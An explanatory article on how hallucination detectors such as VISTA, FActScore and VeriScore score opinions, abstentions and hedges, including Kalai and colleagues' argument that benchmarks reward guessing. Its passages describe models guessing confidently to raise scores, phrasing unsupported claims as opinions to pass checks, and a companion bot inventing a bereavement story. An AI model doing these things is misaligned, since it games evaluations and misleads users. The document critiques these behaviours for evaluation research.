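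The wording of VISTA's sorting prompt may contribute to the confusion. It first defines the opinion label as a claim that "is not a factual assertion that can be verified against the REFERENCE TEXT", then lists opinions, recommendations, personal experiences and conversational remarks. A weak model could easily read the first part as covering any fact that the text doesn't mention. The eight examples also favor the opinion label, with three opinions and two claims that lack evidence. Lewis and colleagues didn't test other wordings, so this is only a plausible explanation.

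Stronger models make such mistakes too when they have no text to check against. In a separate test on refusals, Lewis and colleagues ran VISTA with DeepSeek-V3 and an empty reference text. In one reply, the assistant said that the Iraq War began in 2003, when a coalition led by the United States and Britain invaded Iraq. VISTA labeled the start of the war as lacking evidence and the invasion as an opinion. In another reply, the assistant suggested reaching a friend through mutual contacts, social media or other direct means. VISTA labeled the social media suggestion as lacking evidence and the other two as opinions, although all three came from the same sentence.

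### Disputed cases

Two of the examples in VISTA's sorting prompt have doubtful labels. One is the claim that most people prefer front-loading washing machines because they look more modern. Lewis and colleagues classify it as an opinion because it concerns personal preferences, but a survey could establish what most people prefer and record their reasons. "Front-loading machines look more modern" and "I prefer them" express the speaker's own taste, whereas "most people prefer them" is a statistical claim about other people, so "lacking evidence" would be the better label. The difference matters in a shop, where a customer may choose a machine because it is supposedly popular.

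The other example is "The wizard has seen the Mona Lisa", which the prompt treats as a personal experience and therefore as not factual. A person who says this is making a factual claim, though usually one that can't be checked against a document. If a chatbot says it and means that it has stood in front of the painting, the claim is false, and no document is needed to establish that. The wizards in the original Wizard of Wikipedia conversations were people, but VISTA is meant to evaluate AI systems.

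FaithDial takes the opposite position on such claims. Dziri and colleagues classify "I absolutely love to surf" as partly hallucinated because the assistant is a bot. They also mark as hallucinated a later remark in the same conversation, where the original wizard mentions a hidden cove nearby with great waves. This remark combines a judgment about the waves with a claim that a particular place exists, so a detector that excused all of it as personal experience would miss the invented location.

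VeriScore has a similar difficulty with "My grandpa assembled a TV". Its annotators objected when SAFE extracted this sentence, because it reports a personal experience. Yet VeriScore defines a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state in the real world, and assembling a television is an event. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which describes a faster version of the method, includes the further condition that the claim must be verifiable using reliable external sources such as Wikipedia. This excludes the sentence about the grandfather, but whether a sentence counts as factual now depends partly on what sources exist, so a false claim about an obscure event could also go unchecked.

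A workable rule would exempt preferences and value judgments from needing evidence, but not claims that are merely hard to check. A claim about what other people prefer, what the assistant has done or where something is located can be false, so it would count as factual even when it begins with "I think". Otherwise, developers who train a system to improve its score might unintentionally teach it to phrase unsupported factual claims as opinions.

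### Choosing a policy by use

Customer service mixes small talk with statements that customers rely on when they spend money. If a company counts opinions, it catches every unsupported promise, but its reviewers also have to read many harmless remarks. In the VISTA sample, 227 of the 470 unverified claims are opinions, so even a perfect detector would have 48% of its flags on opinions. Leaving opinions out saves that work but risks missing a claim such as "I checked with the warehouse this morning", which VISTA's definition would treat as a personal experience. A separate label for opinions works best here, provided that statements about stock, prices, company policy and the bot's own actions always count as factual. "The blue one would suit your kitchen" can then pass without evidence, but "You'll have no trouble returning it" has to agree with the returns policy.

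In medical advice, the most dangerous sentence may be a recommendation. VeriScore ignores advice, and VISTA's opinion label includes recommendations, so under either rule "Take two tablets every four hours" could go unchecked. The detector can check it easily by first rewriting it as a claim about the source, such as "The leaflet recommends two tablets every four hours." For this use, it is safer to count anything the source doesn't support as a hallucination. "I'm sorry you're in pain" would then also be flagged, but a reviewer can quickly dismiss that, while a wrong dose that never reaches the reviewer could do serious harm. Where sympathetic remarks are common, developers could exempt a short list of them and still check all advice.

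The case for leaving opinions out is strongest in companionship and emotional support, where they make up much of the conversation and counting them would mostly measure how warm or talkative an assistant is. Sui and colleagues tell their checker to ignore emotional support, generic coping suggestions and "personal reflections or storytelling". The last exemption is risky because they also instruct the assistant not to mention or imply that it is an AI, and it gets full marks on one of their quality scores when it shows no apparent difference from a human friend. An assistant that told a grieving user how it had coped with its own mother's death would probably pass the hallucination check, and the story might raise that quality score.

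FaithDial's rule would catch that story, but it would also reject much of the warmth that people want from a companion. A separate label can distinguish the two if it treats expressions of feeling and biographical claims as different categories. "That sounds exhausting" needs no evidence, but "I went through a divorce too" is a false statement about the speaker, and a user who believes it may give the assistant's advice too much weight.

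## How abstentions change the measured result

An assistant that has no evidence for an answer can say so, and researchers then have to decide how to score the abstention. The reply about the Eiffel Tower, for example, includes "I don't know how long the queue is today". No passage can verify such a statement, so a strict detector flags it just as it would an invented waiting time.

### Kinds of abstention

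| Kind | Invented example | What a detector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal on principle | "I can't give you another visitor's booking details." | whether a policy forbids it |
| Not knowing | "I don't know how long the queue is today." | whether the passage contains the answer |
| Request for clarification | "Which entrance do you mean?" | whether the question was ambiguous |
| Hedged answer | "I think the queue is about an hour." | the waiting time |
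| Partial answer | "The tower is open today, but I don't know how long the queue is." | whether the tower is open |

Researchers define abstention differently. In VISTA, Lewis and colleagues use the label for refusals, uncertainty and lack of knowledge. Kim and colleagues group abstentions with low-confidence answers as "expressed uncertainty", which they separate from hallucination because a reader who sees the doubt has a reason to check. The hedged answer in the table would belong in that category, but a program that extracts the claim "the queue is about an hour" from it would reject that claim for lack of evidence.

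An abstention can also be a mistake. If the retrieved passage gives the tower's height and the assistant says it doesn't know the height, it has failed the user without inventing anything. VISTA's sorting prompt doesn't test for this, because it defines an abstention only by what the claim expresses. FActScore and the whole-reply judge don't test for it either.

### What each method does with "I don't know"

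When the assistant says it doesn't know something, VISTA extracts the statement as a claim, marks it as unverified and labels it an abstention. One unverified claim fails the whole turn, so the admission counts as a hallucination. Lewis and colleagues say this happens in their four test sets. VISTA's memory also leaves out abstentions. If the assistant says it doesn't know how long a queue takes, then two turns later says 40 minutes, VISTA has no record of the earlier admission.

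Lewis and colleagues' version of FActScore rejects abstentions too. In the original FActScore, admitting a lack of information within a biography can lower the score. For example, PerplexityAI wrote that Zamfir Arbore's life "is not well-documented", and the annotators marked this as unsupported. The published prompt for the whole-reply judge mentions only factual claims, so a judge that follows it literally would pass a reply that says only "I don't know".

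Suppose two customer-service bots each answer 100 questions, and the company's documents cover only 70 of them. Both bots answer those 70 correctly. For the remaining 30, the first bot invents answers and the second says it doesn't know. If abstentions count as hallucinations, both bots have a hallucination rate of 30%. Not counting them lowers the second bot's rate to 0% and leaves the first bot's unchanged.

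The choice matters even more in training. Lewis and colleagues plan to explore VISTA as a training signal. If developers rewarded only the turns that VISTA passes, an assistant would gain nothing by admitting ignorance, whereas an invented answer might pass. A reward based on the claim labels could avoid this.

### Leaving unanswered prompts out of the average

FActScore (Min et al., 2023) averages the share of supported facts over only the biographies that a model writes, so abstentions don't lower the score. The version of ChatGPT it tested, now long out of date, abstained on 14.2% of the prompts and scored 58.3% on the rest. Counting each abstention as zero lowers its score to 0.858 × 58.3%, or 50.0%.

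| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Score over answered prompts | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Score with abstentions as zero | 42.3% | 50.0% | 64.9% |
| Facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Supported facts per prompt (approximate) | 11 | 17 | 26 |
| Other facts per prompt (approximate) | 15 | 12 | 11 |

ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT shrinks from 16 points to 8 when abstentions count as zero. The last two rows are rough because they multiply averages. They show that ChatGPT gave about six more supported facts per prompt than InstructGPT and about three fewer unsupported or irrelevant ones, which neither score shows.

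Leaving abstentions out of the average rewards a model for declining hard prompts. ChatGPT's score fell from about 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, so declining to write about obscure people would raise its average. If it had answered the 14.2% of prompts it declined and scored 16% on them, its overall score would have been about 52%. Counting abstentions as zero penalizes refusals too heavily, because a refusal then scores the same as a biography in which every fact is false.

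Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't penalize a model for abstaining too often or writing very little, so they recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of facts beside it. In their automatic evaluation, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores, but GPT-4 declined fewer prompts (12% against 16%) and gave 61 facts per biography instead of 37. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna both scored around 40%, although Alpaca wrote 17 facts per biography and Vicuna 46. A model can also abstain often and still be inaccurate when it answers. StableLM declined a third of the prompts, and only about 17% of the facts it wrote were supported.

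### Why counting abstentions as errors rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary benchmarks encourage models to guess when they are unsure. *Nature* published a version in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even for a stranger's birthday, where p is about 1/365. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rate an abstention below a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

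Their remedy is to tell the model in the instructions how confident it should be before it answers. For a threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average reward for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p > t. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, at t = 0.75 it costs 3, and at t = 0.9 it costs 9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) With t = 0.75, a model that is 60% sure loses 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 80% sure gains 0.2.

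Suppose two models have the same knowledge. Out of 100 questions, each answers 60 with good reason and gets 54 of those right. The cautious model abstains on the other 40, while the guesser answers them too and gets 10 right.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Ordinary score | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 54 | 6 | 40 | 54 | 48 | 36 |
| Guesser | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | 28 | −44 |

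The guesser wins by 10 points under ordinary scoring and loses by 20 or 80 under the penalty rule. Kalai and colleagues want the rule added to established benchmarks, because a few specialized hallucination tests can't outweigh the many popular benchmarks that reward guessing.

### Objections to the argument

Choosing the penalty is difficult. A wrong dose does more harm than a wrong film title, so no single value of t suits every use. Kalai and colleagues agree that the penalty should ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical. They argue that even an arbitrary threshold allows fair grading if the instructions state it, since a model can then adjust its behavior. Without a stated threshold, the best model may depend on whether users dislike errors or abstentions more.

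Kalai and colleagues point out that retrieval does not remove the problem, because a search can fail to find a clear answer, and ordinary scoring then still rewards a guess. They also reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system that looked up answers in a fixed database, used a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be of little use as a conversational partner.

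Kalai and colleagues concede that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are too coarse a set of outcomes for conversation. An assistant can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question. Their definition of an error doesn't cover hidden context. For example, a user might ask about phones, meaning landlines, and get an answer about cellphones. The best response there would be to ask for clarification, but it is unclear how the rule should score that.

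The argument proves that guessing maximizes an ordinary score, but it doesn't show how much of the hallucination in deployed systems comes from this incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes another source. Human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so models trained on their ratings learn to sound confident, and changing the benchmarks would not remove that pressure.

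Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide some experimental support in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*. They trained small models on conversations in which a user reveals a problem piece by piece. For example, a user asks how many vines Steve needs for his cherry tomatoes and only later mentions how many tomatoes Steve eats and how many each vine produces. In some conversations the user never supplies all the pieces, and the model should abstain.

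| Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy kept when the problem arrives in pieces | Unsolvable problems on which it abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| No unsolvable conversations in training | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% unsolvable | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% unsolvable | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% unsolvable | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Rewarding only correct answers made the model abstain less often, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. Adding a small share of unsolvable conversations to the training data and rewarding abstention on them improved both measures. But when half the training conversations were unsolvable, the model often abstained on problems it had all the information to solve. The penalty rule carries less of this risk because a model that always abstains scores zero and gains by answering whenever its confidence exceeds t. Rewarding abstention still requires including questions the model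 should answer.

### Reporting abstentions separately

AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports accuracy and hallucination separately. Its hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, counting only the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Live in the Future reported that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had an accuracy of 57%, the highest on the benchmark until then, but a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. Out of 100 questions, that means about 57 right answers, 38 wrong ones and 5 abstentions. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, GPT-5.5 would score about 19, while a model with the same knowledge that abstained on the other 43 questions would score 57. OpenAI has since released newer models.

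The choice of unanswerable questions also affects the result. In HalluHard's short-answer test, models abstained more often on invented items than on obscure real ones, perhaps because an obscure real name is just familiar enough to prompt a guess. A test using only invented items would then overestimate how often a model admits ignorance in response to questions people really ask.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) show how the choice of denominator can reverse a conclusion. They asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version with a key reference removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models almost always answered the complete versions. They asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time on the incomplete versions, and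 answered the rest.

| | Complete question | Incomplete question |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 98.3% | 66.3% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all prompts | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of answered prompts | 39.1% | 52.0% |

Removing the reference makes the models wrong considerably more often on the prompts they answer, although it seems to make them slightly less prone to error when errors are measured over all prompts. Sadi and colleagues avoid this confusion by reporting both the share of prompts answered and the error rate on those prompts.

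Sadi and colleagues also had to correct figures from an earlier preprint. Two people had scored the replies and agreed closely on which were correct (a kappa of 0.853), but their agreement did not reveal the problem because both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. A later check with the help of an AI model led to 247 replies being relabelled as abstentions, 238 of them replies to incomplete questions. Counting all 238 as errors would raise the error rate on incomplete questions from 52% to about 68%.

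### How well detectors recognize abstentions

Excusing abstentions works only if a detector can find them. Lewis and colleagues tested this with CoCoNot, a 2024 collection of user requests paired with replies that either comply or don't. They first removed two categories of request in which many of the replies labeled noncompliant contained no abstention. One such reply corrected a user who believed the aviator Amelia Earhart was a famous pastry chef. They then drew 250 compliant and 250 noncompliant replies and ran VISTA on them with DeepSeek-V3, an empty reference text and no conversation history.

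| CoCoNot label | VISTA finds an abstention | VISTA finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 231 | 19 | 250 |
| No abstention | 28 | 222 | 250 |

VISTA was right on 453 of the 500 replies, or 90.6%. Its recall was 92.4% and its precision 89.2%.

In seven of the 19 missed abstentions, the extractor left out the abstention when it split the reply into claims. In one case, a user asked for the social media passwords of everyone aged 20 to 25 in London, and the assistant declined and explained why. The extractor listed nine claims about privacy, company policies and resetting a password, but omitted the refusal. An apology followed by "I can't help with that" contains little information, so a model that extracts information can easily skip it.

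In another seven cases, VISTA extracted the content but labeled it an opinion. For example, when asked for a friend's email address, the assistant said that providing personal contact details would violate the friend's privacy, without explicitly refusing. A person understands this as a refusal, but when it is split into separate claims, only general statements about privacy remain. A judge that reads the whole reply might do better, but Lewis and colleagues didn't run one on CoCoNot.

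One miss was a reply consisting of a single period. In the other four, the assistant had complied in another language, so they were not really VISTA's mistakes. For example, a user asked in Spanish how to solve a quadratic equation, and the assistant explained it in Spanish.

Most of the false alarms are disputable too. In 17 of the 28, the assistant declined part of the request and answered the rest. One user asked "where did we place in the world cup in germany", and the assistant replied that it didn't know who "we" meant, asked for the country and year, and added general information about World Cups. CoCoNot labels the whole reply as compliance, but VISTA reasonably labeled two of its claims as abstentions. If VISTA's labels for these 17 replies and the four in other languages are counted as correct, its accuracy rises to 94.8%. In the remaining false alarms, VISTA often mistook words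 such as "might" or "cannot" for an abstention in a reply that did answer the question.

Half the replies in this test are abstentions, far more than in most conversations. If only 50 of 1,000 replies were abstentions and the error rates stayed the same, VISTA would correctly label 46 of them but also mislabel 106 other replies as abstentions, so only 30% of its abstention labels would be right. Even without the partial answers, it would mislabel about 42 replies. A team that automatically skipped checking every reply labeled an abstention could therefore miss many hallucinations.

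The number of abstentions VISTA finds depends heavily on the model running it. People labeled 22 of the 888 claims in the relabeled sample as abstentions, and the eight models found between 2 and 20 of them.

| Model | Abstentions found (of 22) | Abstentions passed as verified | Claims labeled as abstentions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 35 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20 | 1 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 | 0 | 36 |
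| GPT-5 | 18 | 1 | 29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13 | 0 | 27 |
| Mistral-7B | 13 | 0 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 18 | 2 |

Llama-3.1-70B passed 18 of the 22 cases as verified. It may have judged whether the assistant really lacked the knowledge, rather than whether the passage stated this. The more successful models overuse the abstention label, mostly on claims that people classified as opinions. Such claims account for 17 of DeepSeek-V3's 36 abstention labels. With only 22 cases, differences of one or two are not meaningful. DeepSeek's own labels also helped select the conversations.

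A single question to a judge model may be enough if the only goal is to detect abstentions. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether a reply conveyed that the problem couldn't be solved yet, and compared its verdicts with human labels on 100 math examples, half of them solvable. GPT-4o matched the human labels on 92% of the replies from the original Qwen2.5-7B and 97% of those from the version trained to abstain. The higher figure is unsurprising because that version was trained to write the word "Abstain". Missing information in a math problem is also easier to recognize than a tactful refusal, so these figures don't show that GPT-4o would beat VISTA on CoCoNot.

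### Hedged answers

A hedge gives the user some warning, which is a reason to treat it more leniently than a flat assertion, but models hedge too rarely and too indiscriminately for this to help much. In Sadi and colleagues' experiment, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. Counting every hedged answer as an abstention would lower the error rate over both versions of the questions only from about 44% to 40%.

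The models also rarely showed that they had filled a gap in the question. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They mentioned the missing context or said what they had assumed in only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions. If a model answers "Assuming you mean Geronimo, he was an Apache" instead of just "Apache", the user can catch a misunderstanding.

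Detectors may be better at finding expressed uncertainty than at finding confident errors. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two language models and found that detectors flagged expressed uncertainty more often than hallucinations. A detector tested on a mixture of the two can therefore score well largely because it flags responses that openly express uncertainty.

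The way Kim and colleagues labeled questions complicates that reading, however. They asked the model each question in up to 30 paraphrases, and also varied the instructions and sampling settings. They labeled a question as expressed uncertainty if the original answer was wrong, no variant produced a right one and at least one variant led the model to admit doubt. The original answer might still have sounded entirely confident, so some of the flags may fall on confident errors that a user would want a detector to catch. Scoring detectors separately on answers that openly admit doubt and on those that don't would show how many do.
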